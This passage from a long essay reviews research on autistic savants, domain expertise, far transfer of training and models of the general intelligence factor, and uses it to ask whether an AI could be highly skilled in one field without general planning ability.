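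The savant artists drew more than twice as many patterns as the other autistic adults, and a larger share of their patterns followed the instructions. The artists did about as well as the adults with learning difficulties. But they repeated themselves about as often as everyone else: 27% of their patterns were repeats or near-repeats, against 29% and 27% in the other groups. Patients with frontal damage had the most trouble with tests that required them to switch away from what they were doing, and avoiding repetition is the part of design fluency most like that. The artists' advantage over the other autistic adults may therefore come more from ease with a pencil than from better control.

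The groups did not differ significantly in card sorting. Crane and colleagues took this to mean that savant artists have spared executive abilities only within their own domain. The evidence for that limit is weak, because the autistic adults without talent and the adults with learning difficulties did not differ significantly in card sorting either. The savants completed the most stages. With nine people in a group, two averages have to differ by about a full standard deviation to be significantly different, and the gap between the savants and the other autistic adults was about half that.

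A year later, in *Creativity in savant artists with autism* (2012), Pring and colleagues compared the same nine artists with similar groups and with nine art students aged 16 to 18. An examiner had judged the students' art to be about as good as the savants', and both groups spent about ten hours a week on art. In the drawing tasks, each person turned squiggles and pairs of parallel lines into pictures. In a task without drawing, they combined two, three or four cut-out shapes into something recognisable, such as an umbrella made from a semicircle and a letter J.

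| Measure | Savant artists | Other autistic adults | Adults with learning difficulties | Art students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design fluency: patterns drawn | 29.4 | 12.3 | 27.6 | not tested |
| Design fluency: patterns that kept to the rules | 57% | 38% | 57% | not tested |
| Card sorting: stages completed, out of 6 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Card sorting: errors, in up to 48 cards | 17.2 | 21.9 | 17.4 | not tested |
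| Pictures from parallel lines: details added per picture | 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Pictures from parallel lines: originality, out of 3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Both drawing tasks: different kinds of subject, out of 20 | 12.7 | 10.2 | 12.9 | 18.0 |
| Four shapes: recognisable designs judged original | 44% | 17% | 14% | 47% |

The students outscored everyone else on every drawing measure. The savants added more detail than the other two groups when they started from parallel lines, but their ideas were no more original or varied. Two groups can therefore produce art of similar quality but differ greatly when asked to think up twenty pictures on the spot. The students had much higher IQs, about 114 on average, so this comparison can't show whether general intelligence or autism makes the difference.

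Pring and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that the savants were more original than the other two groups when they worked with shapes. The savants did not differ significantly from either the other autistic adults or the adults with learning difficulties (p = 0.09 for the latter). The percentages also come from very few designs, since the savants made only about three recognisable ones each with four shapes.

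None of these tests measures general planning. The artists' drawings offer some clues, but people have interpreted them in opposite ways. Savant artists rarely erase anything, which could mean that they plan every line or that they don't check their work. Nadia, an autistic girl who had hardly any language but drew animals in perspective from the age of three and a half, began anywhere on the page and often ran off the edge. The British artist Stephen Wiltshire, who draws cityscapes from memory, has also paid little attention to centring his drawings. Autistic people tend to do better on tightly constrained tests than on open-ended ones, so open-ended tests such as the Hotel Task or the Multiple Errands Test would be much more informative than card sorting. There seems to be no study of savants that used either test.

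### Four difficult cases

Christopher, whom the linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli studied for many years, is perhaps the closest known case to exceptional skill with limited general planning. He could read, write or translate about fifteen to twenty languages, but he lived in sheltered accommodation because he could not look after himself. He scored far below average on non-verbal intelligence tests and could not manage noughts and crosses. Smith and Tsimpli taught him Berber, which he picked up quickly, and an invented language called Epun, which included some rules that occur in no human language. He struggled with those rules, while student volunteers could work some of them out as puzzles. His talent for languages did not extend to solving problems, even problems about language. It was not wholly isolated either, since his English was good and his verbal IQ was close to normal.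 He was best at vocabulary and the forms of words, and he tended to translate word by word.

Anderson, O'Connor and Hermelin examined a young autistic man who had almost no speech but could recognise prime numbers and break other numbers into their factors. They concluded that he calculated the answers. One can check whether 221 is prime by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, because if it is not prime, it must have a prime factor smaller than its square root, which is just under 15. It is not prime, since it equals 13 times 17. The method takes several steps in the right order, so a person with a very low measured IQ can carry out a long procedure. But he did not need general planning for it, because the steps are the same for every number, the goal never changes, and it is obvious when the job is finished.

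Kim Peek, the American who inspired the film *Rain Man*, was not autistic. He was born without a corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. He could read both pages of an open book at once, one with each eye, and he remembered thousands of books. His memory covered history, geography, music and sport, so "isolated skill" describes it poorly. But he could not live independently, and his father helped him with everyday tasks such as dressing. His brain damage also affected his movement, and nobody appears to have measured how much of his dependence came from a failure of planning.

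It is unclear whether James Henry Pullen lacked general planning ability at all. He spent most of his life in the Earlswood Asylum in Surrey, where he died in 1916. He was almost deaf and hardly spoke, and he was a superb woodworker. He spent about seven years building a model of the steamship *Great Eastern*, for which he made thousands of rivets and a set of lifeboats. To finish it, he had to decide what to make, put the stages in a sensible order and keep returning to the work for years. The asylum gave him a workshop, materials and meals, so he did not have to plan for those. But he could plan despite his diagnosis, and his deafness may account for much of his apparent lack of intelligence.

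### Where the skills come from

One popular explanation is that autistic people tend to see details before wholes. Someone who sees a scene as separate lines may find it easier to copy. Researchers often test this with block design, in which a person has to break a pattern into parts to reproduce it with coloured blocks. Pring, Ryder and colleagues, in *Local and global processing in savant artists with autism* (2010), found that the nine artists scored 12.2, against a population average of 10. The autistic adults without talent scored only 8.2, so autism alone did not bring the advantage. But psychology students scored 12.0 and art students 14.2. The ten calendar calculators O'Connor tested also had unexceptional block design scores, so an eye for detail may help with drawing but does not seem to explain calendar calculation.

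*Explaining and inducing savant skills* goes further and proposes that everyone has savant skills. It argues that most people are aware only of the brain's finished interpretation of what they sense, while savants have "privileged access" to the raw detail. Cases in which a skill appears after brain damage seem to support this. Treffert mentions a boy of eight who began to calculate dates after surgeons removed the left half of his brain. Bruce Miller described twelve people with frontotemporal dementia who developed artistic or musical skills, and Marsa reports that the paintings of some improved as the disease progressed. These patients are especially relevant here because this dementia also damages planning. But they grew up with healthy brains and had decades to learn how to see and use their hands. The disease may have freed a skill, or it may only have given them a compulsion to paint,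 which led to a lot of practice.

Practice explains more of savant skill than people used to think. Rex Lewis-Clack, a blind autistic pianist with an intellectual disability, got a keyboard at the age of two and, his mother told Marsa, "would play until he dropped from exhaustion". He did not need to plan his practice, because the keyboard was always there and a teacher took over the planning when he was five. The best available explanation of how someone could acquire an outstanding skill without planning well is probably that an obsession keeps them at the task and other people arrange the rest. Practice does not explain everything about Lewis-Clack, who has perfect pitch and once played all 21 of Chopin's nocturnes when he had studied or played only six.

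Some of the evidence on calendar calculation is also consistent with the skill coming from practice. In *It will happen on the 32nd of the month*, Budge describes how Cowan and O'Connor compared six savants with JC, a mathematics professor at Princeton who had invented his own method as a teenager. JC was faster than all but one of the savants on dates in the twentieth century, and faster than all of them on dates between 2079 and 2099. On dates as far ahead as the year 820,000, he matched the best of them. He had trouble only with the reverse question of naming years in which 1 March falls on a Wednesday, which some of the savants could list quickly in order.

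Cowan was not convinced that practice alone explains calendar calculation, which often appears suddenly between the ages of five and eight, apparently without teaching. He followed two boys, aged five and six, who studied calendars deliberately but had also found regularities for themselves. Both were exceptionally good at arithmetic. He thought the only way to settle the question was to give a group of children calendars and a little instruction and see what happened, but he did not expect parents to volunteer their children.

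The boys' arithmetic suggests another explanation, that some savants have better general abilities than their diagnosis or IQ implies. In *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants with autism spectrum* (2017), autistic children with savant skills had highly superior working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They also did better on tests of analytic skill than autistic children without savant skills. Mike Anderson, who studied the prime-number calculator, has a theory of intelligence that allows for this, because it separates the basic speed at which a mind processes information from specialised modules, such as one for understanding other people. A damaged module could lower someone's IQ score while leaving the speed intact.

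These explanations are compatible. A child might begin with good perception or a good working memory, become obsessed with calendars or a piano, and practise for thousands of hours. If so, the skill depends on some of the same abilities other people use, so it is less isolated than it looks.

It is also doubtful whether savants can do anything that a trained person without a disability cannot. Neuroscience News (2013) reports that Yusnier Viera, who is not autistic, holds world records for naming the weekday of any date in the past 400 years in less than a second. The mathematician A. C. Aitken could calculate dates too, according to *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*. Peek's memory and Lewis-Clack's playing are harder to match, but they are mostly known from demonstrations and the accounts of people close to them. This doubt does limited harm to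 the argument from human cases, because even if training could bring other people to the same level, it would be remarkable for someone with little general planning ability to reach it.

### Objections to the label

The oldest name for savants, "idiot savant", has gone out of use, but the newer terms have critics too. Meilleur and colleagues use "talents" and "strengths" to avoid the discriminatory assumptions they see in the usual vocabulary. They also say "autistic individual" instead of "person with autism", citing the autistic activist Jim Sinclair. The music theorist Joseph Straus, writing from the standpoint of disability studies, has objected to treating an autistic person's skill as a medical curiosity when the person might simply be good at something. Many autistic people also dislike the stereotype, made famous by *Rain Man*, that every autistic person has a special gift.

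Laurent Mottron, a psychiatrist who worked on the prevalence study with Meilleur, objects that conventional intelligence tests underrate autistic people because they depend on time limits, spoken instructions and familiarity with the culture. He argues that the "islands of genius" in supposedly very impaired people disappear on a fairer test, because their general ability was never as low as it looked. The prevalence study gives him some support. Its autistic participants averaged 0.85 standard deviations below the norm on the Wechsler scales, equivalent to an IQ of 87, but 0.54 above it on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern test of fluid intelligence, equivalent to about 108. Not everyone took both tests, however.

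A savant may have good fluid intelligence despite a low Wechsler score. Duncan found the reverse in patients with frontal damage, who had lost fluid intelligence but still scored well on the Wechsler. Anyone who calls a savant's general ability limited therefore has to say which test they mean. But Mottron's objection doesn't apply to every case, since the nine savant artists also took Raven's test and still averaged 84.

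### Skills in which savants are missing

No documented savant's outstanding skill appears to be military or business strategy, experimental science or running an organisation. The surveys of autistic people that Meilleur and colleagues compiled list memory, music, drawing, calculation, reading and spatial skills, with a few mechanical and computing skills. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (2018) lists similar skills, including memory (26 cases), art (16) and mathematics (16). Its 25 cases classed as "other" could include something unusual, and parents do not report skills they are not asked about. Even so, a savant who excelled at commanding an army or running a company would have attracted at least as much attention as one who can name the weekday of a date in the year 9999.

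The gap in known savant skills may come partly from the definition, which requires limited general abilities. Someone who ran a large company well would need to set goals, deal with people and respond to surprises, so nobody would describe their general abilities as limited. Temple Grandin, an autistic animal scientist who designs calmer surroundings for livestock, has a strong visual imagination, but her successful scientific career also shows an ability to plan. The gap also fits the known skills, which involve stable material or quick feedback. A calendar does not change while someone studies it, and a pianist hears a wrong note immediately. An experimenter, however, has to decide which question is worth asking and may wait months to learn that it was the wrong one.

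## Expertise: how narrow it is and what it rests on

Fields without savants, such as strategy and experimental science, have plenty of experts. Domain expertise is high skill in one field, acquired through long practice. Most experts can plan as well as anyone else, so studying them cannot show whether a skill can exist without general planning. But psychologists can find many experts, and even train them from scratch, so they know a good deal about what expert skill consists of and how much general ability it requires.

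### Patterns in memory

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chessboard for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner, then asked each to rebuild the position from memory. In positions of about 25 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, all three got only a few right, and the master lost his advantage.

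So the master did not have a better memory in general. He recognised groups of pieces that he had seen many times, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as a single item. Chase and Simon called these groups chunks. They identified them partly by timing, because players tended to put down the pieces of one chunk in quick succession and then pause. Simon later put the number of chunks a master knows at very roughly 50,000. Many chunks are linked to a response, so a strong player who sees a familiar pattern often thinks of a good move at once. (Later experiments found that masters do keep a small advantage on random boards, probably because a few familiar groups turn up there by chance.)

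*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes how SF, a student with an ordinary memory, built up a skill of this kind. He practised repeating lists of random digits, heard at one per second, for about an hour a day, several days a week, for more than a year and a half. The longest list he could repeat grew from 7 digits to 79. SF was a keen runner, and he turned groups of digits into race times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. He turned other groups into ages or dates, and later organised the groups into larger ones. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six, which shows that practice had given him an efficient way to store digits without improving his memory for letters.

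The psychologist Gary Klein found something similar in people who make decisions under pressure. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* retells his example of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a small fire. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he did not know about. At first he could not explain his order and put it down to extrasensory perception. On Klein's account, experts match what they see to familiar situations, and so know what to aim for, what to watch and what usually works. A novice has to reason through the options and often does badly anyway. If nothing familiar fits, the expert has to reason too, by imagining how the situation arose and what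 each action would lead to.

### How little carries over to other tasks

SF's failure with letters is typical. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, distinguish near transfer, where practice helps with closely related tasks, from far transfer, where it helps with very different ones. Studying algebra would produce near transfer if it made someone better at geometry, and far transfer if it made them better at Chinese.

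They summarise a meta-analysis of meta-analyses covering 332 samples and nearly 22,000 people. The table gives some of its results for far transfer, in standard deviations. The first column includes studies with any kind of comparison group. The second includes only studies whose comparison group also did some activity, and its results are corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

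| Training | All studies | Active comparison groups, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Exercise games, older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Average over all types of training | 0.12 | 0.00 |

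An effect of 0.12 would be about two IQ points, and it disappears after the corrections. People who expect to improve may try harder on the second test, which would explain why the results depend on whether the comparison group was also given an activity. Near transfer remained when the researchers allowed for such placebo effects.

Many researchers in the field object to this kind of pooling. They argue that each form of training should have its own pattern of effects, so an average could hide one that works. Gobet and Sala reply that they tested this and found that results differ between kinds of training no more than would be expected by chance. That is a good answer for working memory training, which has had dozens of trials, but a weaker one for chess, where the corrected figure rests on only three samples.

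More recent reviews are consistent with this. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reaches that conclusion about general perceptual and cognitive training for athletes. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, a review of people with mild cognitive impairment, found that even near transfer was uncertain. Six trials with 376 participants gave an average effect of 0.14, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.23 to 0.50.

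These courses are much shorter than the years it takes to become an expert, so they do not rule out that a lifetime of chess slightly improves general thinking ability. But SF practised for over 200 hours without improving his memory for letters, so people evidently can improve enormously at one thing without improving at others. That fits Ngo's view that training produces what it rewards and little else. However, all these trainees already had general intelligence when they started, so training may have had little to add to it.

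### How much general ability an expert needs

Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker argued in *A Day at the Races* (1986) that people can reason in very complex ways about one subject whatever their IQ. They studied 30 men who had gone to the racetrack regularly for years. The men read the facts about each horse and predicted which would have the shortest odds when betting closed. Ceci and Liker classed 14 of them as experts. The experts let the importance of one fact, such as a horse's speed in an earlier race, depend on several others, rather than just adding up the horse's good and bad points. The experts and the rest had about the same average IQ, close to 100, and among the experts IQ was unrelated to how complex their reasoning was.

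Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry replied in *Is It Smart to Play the Horses?* (1988) that the study could not support this conclusion, and Ceci and Liker defended it the same year. The small sample is a serious problem because, in a group of 14, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, and few correlations between IQ and skill at a job are that high. The study shows that a man with an average IQ can become an expert handicapper, but not that IQ makes no difference.

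There is much more evidence for chess. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with almost 1,800 players. Chess skill had a correlation of 0.24 with fluid intelligence, which means that differences in fluid intelligence account for about 6% of the differences in skill. Correlations with short-term memory, processing speed and stored knowledge were about the same size. The correlation with fluid intelligence was higher in young players (0.32) than in adults (0.11), and higher in unranked players (0.32) than in ranked ones (0.14).

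Fluid intelligence may help people learn chess and matter less once they have stored enough patterns. But restriction of range would also lower the correlation among stronger players. If nearly everyone in a group is bright, differences in intelligence cannot explain much of the difference in skill, even if intelligence was important in getting them there. Similarly, height matters a great deal for becoming a professional basketball player but is a poor guide to which professionals are best.

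To see how large the effect is, suppose that ability has a correlation of 0.5 with skill in the whole population. Ability then accounts for 25% of the variance in skill, and practice, luck and everything else for the other 75%. In a group where the spread of ability (its standard deviation) is half as large, the variance of ability is a quarter as large, so its contribution falls from 25 to 6.25 while the other 75 stays the same. Ability now accounts for 6.25 parts out of 81.25, or about 8%, and the correlation is 0.28. In general, if the correlation in the population is *r* and the group has a fraction *u* of the population's spread, the correlation in the group is *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²).

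By this formula, restriction of range could explain the whole drop from 0.32 to 0.14 only if ranked players varied about 42% as much as unranked ones. That is a severe restriction, so intelligence probably matters less to players who already know a lot.

Studying only highly skilled people can even make the correlation between intelligence and skill negative. In *Does Chess Need Intelligence?* (2007), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet studied 57 young players and found that practice mattered most but intelligence helped too. Among the best 23, the more intelligent children were, if anything, slightly weaker players, and they had practised less. A child can get into an elite group by being very bright or by practising very hard, so the less bright members are often the ones who practised most.

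In research careers, general ability seems to keep mattering even at very high levels. Sotala cites the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people, mostly from the top 1% in ability. Of those in the lowest quarter of that 1%, 20% earned a doctorate and 0.4% got tenure at one of the top 50 American universities. In the highest quarter, the figures were 32% and 3%. In the lowest quarter, 3.8% earned patents, compared with 7.5% in the highest and 19% in a separate group with ability at the one-in-10,000 level. Ability may not be the whole cause, since talented people may also get better teachers and jobs. But research is much closer than chess to the work a pivotal act would need, and the human evidence on research gives no sign that experts stop needing general ability.

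### Closed domains and open ones

Chess is a closed domain, with stable patterns and quick, clear feedback. The rules never change, and a player who makes a bad move usually finds out within minutes. In an open domain, each case differs from the last and the result may come years later or not at all. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which the experts who perform well include chess masters, weather forecasters, test pilots, physicists and mathematicians, and those who perform badly include stockbrokers, court judges, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. An intelligence analyst may face a new kind of question every time and never find out the right answer, so analysts learn less from years in the job than they should.

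Daniel Kahneman, who was sceptical of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who admired it, agreed in 2009 on when to trust it. The domain must contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A domain can meet the first condition even if luck plays a large part, as in poker and war. They thought firefighting and medicine met it fairly well and long-term political forecasting hardly met it. In a 2014 meta-analysis by Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, practice explained about a quarter of the differences in skill at games but only around 1% in the professions.

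The best evidence on politics comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. The average expert did roughly as well as random guessing, and worse than simple rules such as predicting that recent trends would continue. Specialists were no better in their own field than well-informed people from other fields. Experts who drew on many different ideas did better than those who explained everything with one.

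But some people can forecast politics well over shorter periods. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test by a given date. Tetlock scored them with the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect forecasts, 0.5 for always saying 50% and 2 for being certain and wrong every time. After a year the best of them, whom he called superforecasters, scored 0.25, against 0.37 for the others. After the second year the superforecasters scored 0.07. Teamwork, which lowered scores by between 0.02 and 0.08 that year, may explain part of the improvement, and the questions may also have been easier. Superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were at 100 days. For events three to five years away, accuracy falls towards chance. A newspaper reported that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts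 with access to secret data by about 30%, but the only source was an unnamed participant, and the agencies have not confirmed it.

Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects they were asked about. Sotala describes how one of them, Bill Flack, tried to predict whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. Flack first found out whether polonium would survive in a body for years. Then he listed the ways it could have got there, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by a Palestinian enemy, and someone tampering with the body after death, and looked into what each would have required. His success depended on deciding what he needed to know and in what order, which is part of general planning. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that superforecasters scored higher on intelligence tests than about 80% of the population.

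People can become outstanding in closed domains such as chess by storing patterns, and general ability makes only a modest difference among them. Stored patterns are less useful in open domains, where good performance depends more on general methods of inquiry. If a world-altering task is mostly of the open kind, human expertise gives little reason to think that a system without general planning could do it.

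### What Sotala infers about AI

Sotala, writing when the Go program AlphaGo was still new, used this research to ask how far and how fast AI could surpass people. He divided expertise into recognising patterns and running mental simulations with them. Klein had found that people's simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory can hold no more. A computer could include many more causes and investigate several possibilities at once. It might also not need slow experience of the world. Chess players learn a lot from old games by guessing the grandmaster's next move and then checking what it was, and AlphaGo learned from records of human games and from playing itself.

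He also points out that a domain can become easier to predict. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories. A computer could already judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly better than their friends could. So a domain that is hard for us to predict may be easier for a machine with more data, and the boundary between predictable domains like chess and unpredictable ones like politics could move.

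Sotala thought that mathematics relied strongly on recognising patterns, and that a theorem prover guided by a neural network, much like the one Yudkowsky later imagined, might surpass people at it. His reasoning supports the idea of a superhuman mathematician with little general planning. In a footnote he suggests, a little cheekily by his own admission, that general intelligence matters least to people in exactly the fields that AI can master without it. These fields have objective measures of success, and he thought AI's results in them provided little evidence about fields that do require general intelligence.

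This use of the evidence has two weaknesses. First, Sotala assumes that machines will acquire expertise roughly as people do, mainly because nobody has offered a serious alternative account of how expertise works. Second, he was interested in how quickly a broadly capable AI could become an expert. His forecasting machine would find a new subject, read about it and assign parts of the question to separate lines of research. Doing this involves planning, so the machine would not be narrow.

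### The case of von Neumann

The dispute over John von Neumann is about whether the very best minds can be narrow. When Ngo raised how much people vary, Yudkowsky replied that human oddities already begin to fade between the "village idiot" and Einstein. As evidence, he described von Neumann as "a fairly reflective fellow" who helped generalise the theory of utility functions. With the economist Oskar Morgenstern, von Neumann proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few simple conditions acts as if they give each outcome a number, called its utility, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. He was also politically engaged, and served on the US Atomic Energy Commission from 1955 until he died in 1957.

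A commenter on the conversation doubted that von Neumann lived by his own theory. He was terrified of dying, but he overate all his life and drove recklessly. According to a book the commenter quoted, he supposedly wrecked a car about once a year, sometimes while singing and steering in time with the music, and people in Princeton named a junction after his accidents. Someone who weighed expected utilities would avoid small risks of death for a moment's fun. Another commenter replied that overeating may be a reasonable trade for years of good work, that changing a habit takes effort better used elsewhere, and that occasional foolish behaviour is weak evidence about how someone pursues what matters most to him.

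Yudkowsky's evidence shows that von Neumann had wide interests and understood rational choice in theory, but not that he applied the theory to his own life. These are separate abilities, as patients such as EVR show, who could give sensible advice but could not follow it. Von Neumann's driving shows that he was careless about his own safety, but he could hardly have managed his career in mathematics, computing and government if he had been unable to plan. The commenter's evidence therefore counts against Yudkowsky's claim that human oddities fade near the top, but it does not show that von Neumann was a narrow specialist.

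Much of what people say about von Neumann is also legend. Halmos (1973), in *The Legend of John von Neumann*, repeats the story that he could memorise a column of the telephone book at sight, but adds "it is said". Even if every story is true, he is one man, famous partly for his versatility. His case shows that great mathematical ability can go with breadth, but we can't tell from the stories whether he needed that breadth to do the mathematics. Ngo took the oddities of human minds as a sign that his own suggestions about AI were less unlikely than Yudkowsky thought.

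### Narrow performance and narrow learners

The main weakness in any comparison between experts and narrow AI is that every human expert, however narrow the resulting skill, learned the field with a general mind. SF could remember digits and not letters, but he noticed himself that digits could stand for race times, and he kept improving the method for more than a year. The racetrack handicappers worked out for themselves which facts mattered. A chess master has to decide what to study, find good opponents and change a style of play that has stopped working. Savants are slightly closer to narrow AI, since an obsession and other people's help can replace some of the planning that practice normally needs.

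The studies of far transfer have the same limitation. Adults whose memory training improved only their memory for similar tasks could already reason, plan and learn new subjects, so the training did not have to create these abilities. A neural network starts training with none of them. Yudkowsky's view is that a hard enough task may force the training to produce them, but we cannot test this by studying adults who already have them.

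Yudkowsky attributed the difference between chess players and colonisers of the galaxy partly to the ability to learn new domains. People learned to fly into space although they had not evolved to do so. He then asked whether an AI could design nanotechnology as a beaver builds dams, using specialised learning abilities and no general one. A beaver is narrow in what it can learn as well as in what it can do, which makes it a better model for narrow AI than a chess master is. Yudkowsky noted that no animal has evolved to smelt iron and make itself claws, although iron claws would be useful. But he accepted that this is not a reliable guide to machines, because no animal plays chess either, and computers do.

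## The general factor: what correlated test scores do and do not show

Chess skill correlates only weakly with general ability, but scores on mental tests correlate with one another much more consistently. People who score well on one test, such as vocabulary, tend to score well on almost any other, such as mental arithmetic. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. Charles Spearman reported it in 1904, and few findings in psychology have held up as well. The correlations are moderate. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of about 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

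Someone who expects machines to have very uneven abilities can accept all of this. The argument from g also assumes that abilities are correlated because they have a common source. Spearman thought so, but other psychologists have since found several ways the same correlations could arise without a common source.

### Spearman's model

Spearman supposed that each person has a certain amount of g, and that every test score combines g with something specific to the test:

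*score = loading × g + specific part*

All the quantities are in standard deviations from the average, and the loading is the correlation between the test and g. The specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with one another, so two tests correlate only because both depend on g. Their correlation is the product of their loadings. If the loadings are 0.8 and 0.7, the correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the differences in scores (the variance) that g accounts for, here 64% and 49%.

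The model can fail to fit the data because only four loadings must account for the six correlations among four tests. For example, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 multiplied by that between tests 3 and 4 must equal the correlation between tests 1 and 3 multiplied by that between tests 2 and 4. Real scores break this rule when some tests resemble each other, as two vocabulary tests do, because those tests have more in common than g. Modern versions therefore put broad abilities, such as fluid and crystallized intelligence, between g and the individual tests.

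In human samples, g usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), which looks for a similar factor in AI. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60%. The figure depends on how many tests are used and how strongly they correlate. If *n* tests all correlate at *r*, the largest single component accounts for (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n* of the variance, which is 37% for ten tests that correlate at 0.30. Even if the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for 10% with ten tests and 25% with four. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (2026) reports 38.9% for 76,783 people who took four short tests, which is only about 14 percentage points more than four uncorrelated tests would give. Even when g accounts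 for 50% of the variance, the other half comes from specific abilities and measurement error.

### The same correlations without a general faculty

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that Spearman's correlations could arise without g. Suppose that the mind has 1,000 small, independent elements, and that each person is strong in some and weak in others by chance. Each test draws on a random selection of elements, and the score is their sum. If one test draws on 640 elements and another on 490, they will share about 314, and their scores will have a correlation of 314 / √(640 × 490), or 0.56. In general, tests that draw on fractions *p* and *q* of the pool correlate at √(*pq*). Factor analysis of such scores would produce a general factor with loadings of √*p* and √*q*, here 0.8 and 0.7, though nothing in the mind corresponds to it.

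In Thomson's model, a skill correlates with planning only to the extent that both use the same elements. Someone could excel at a skill that draws on a small part of the pool and still plan badly. However, a skill that draws on most of the pool requires strength in most of the elements, including many that planning needs. The model therefore gives some support to the idea that a sufficiently demanding task brings other abilities with it, even if those abilities have no common source.

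Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, both defenders of g, objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should draw on few elements. They also pointed out that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, although the two tasks look nearly the same. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), van der Maas, Kan and colleagues doubt that these observations are robust. They think some overlap is inevitable, because it seems impossible to design a test that measures only one thing.

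In mutualism, the abilities start out independent and help one another to grow. Vocabulary helps a child to reason, for instance, and reasoning helps the child to work out what new words mean. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, adapted equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ

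Here *x*ᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ is its growth rate and *K*ᵢ is the level it would reach alone, which depends on genes and environment. The first term describes growth that levels off at *K*ᵢ. The second term adds the boost from every other ability *j*, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the strength of that boost. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so each ability ends up at the level it would reach alone plus a contribution from the others.

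Very weak help between abilities is enough to produce the correlation of about 0.30 usually found in real tests. If ten abilities have independent limits that vary equally, each point of one ability only has to add 0.06 of a point to each of the others. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that if all the interactions are equally strong, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings, so no one could tell the two apart from a single round of testing.

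Under mutualism, a person who loses planning as an adult can keep skills that have already grown, as the frontal patients did. A child who never plans well loses only what planning would have added to each skill. A high limit for one ability, or help from outside, could outweigh that loss. The economist William Dickens has described how a child who is good at basketball gets better coaching and improves further, and savants who find a teacher may benefit in the same way.

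The evidence that abilities help one another is mixed. A 2026 study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren concluded that associative learning and fluid intelligence strengthen each other over time. A reanalysis from the same year, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, found that the results do not establish this. If abilities begin independent and become linked, g loadings should rise during childhood. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, followed 17,979 American children from kindergarten to fifth grade and found no such rise. The loading for mathematics was 0.88 in kindergarten and 0.84 in fifth grade. The links could still have formed before the age of five, but that would make mutualism harder to test.

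Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016 as an updated version of Thomson's idea. They replaced his unspecified elements with processes that psychologists have studied, mainly in research on working memory. Some are executive processes, such as keeping attention on the task, which people use with words, numbers and shapes. Others are specific to one kind of material. Many tests need the same executive processes, so all scores correlate, and similar tests correlate more because they share specific processes too. But *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that no single process is needed for every item on every test, so there is no general ability.

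Kovacs and Conway also suppose that a person needs to use all the processes required by an item at the same time. Someone with a superb feel for numbers may fail a number puzzle because they lose track of an intermediate result. Of the three alternatives to g, this one makes it least likely that someone with poor executive functions will be outstanding at demanding, unfamiliar work. It readily allows them to excel at skills that make few executive demands once learned, and naming weekdays from memorised calendars may be one.

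### The case for a real common cause

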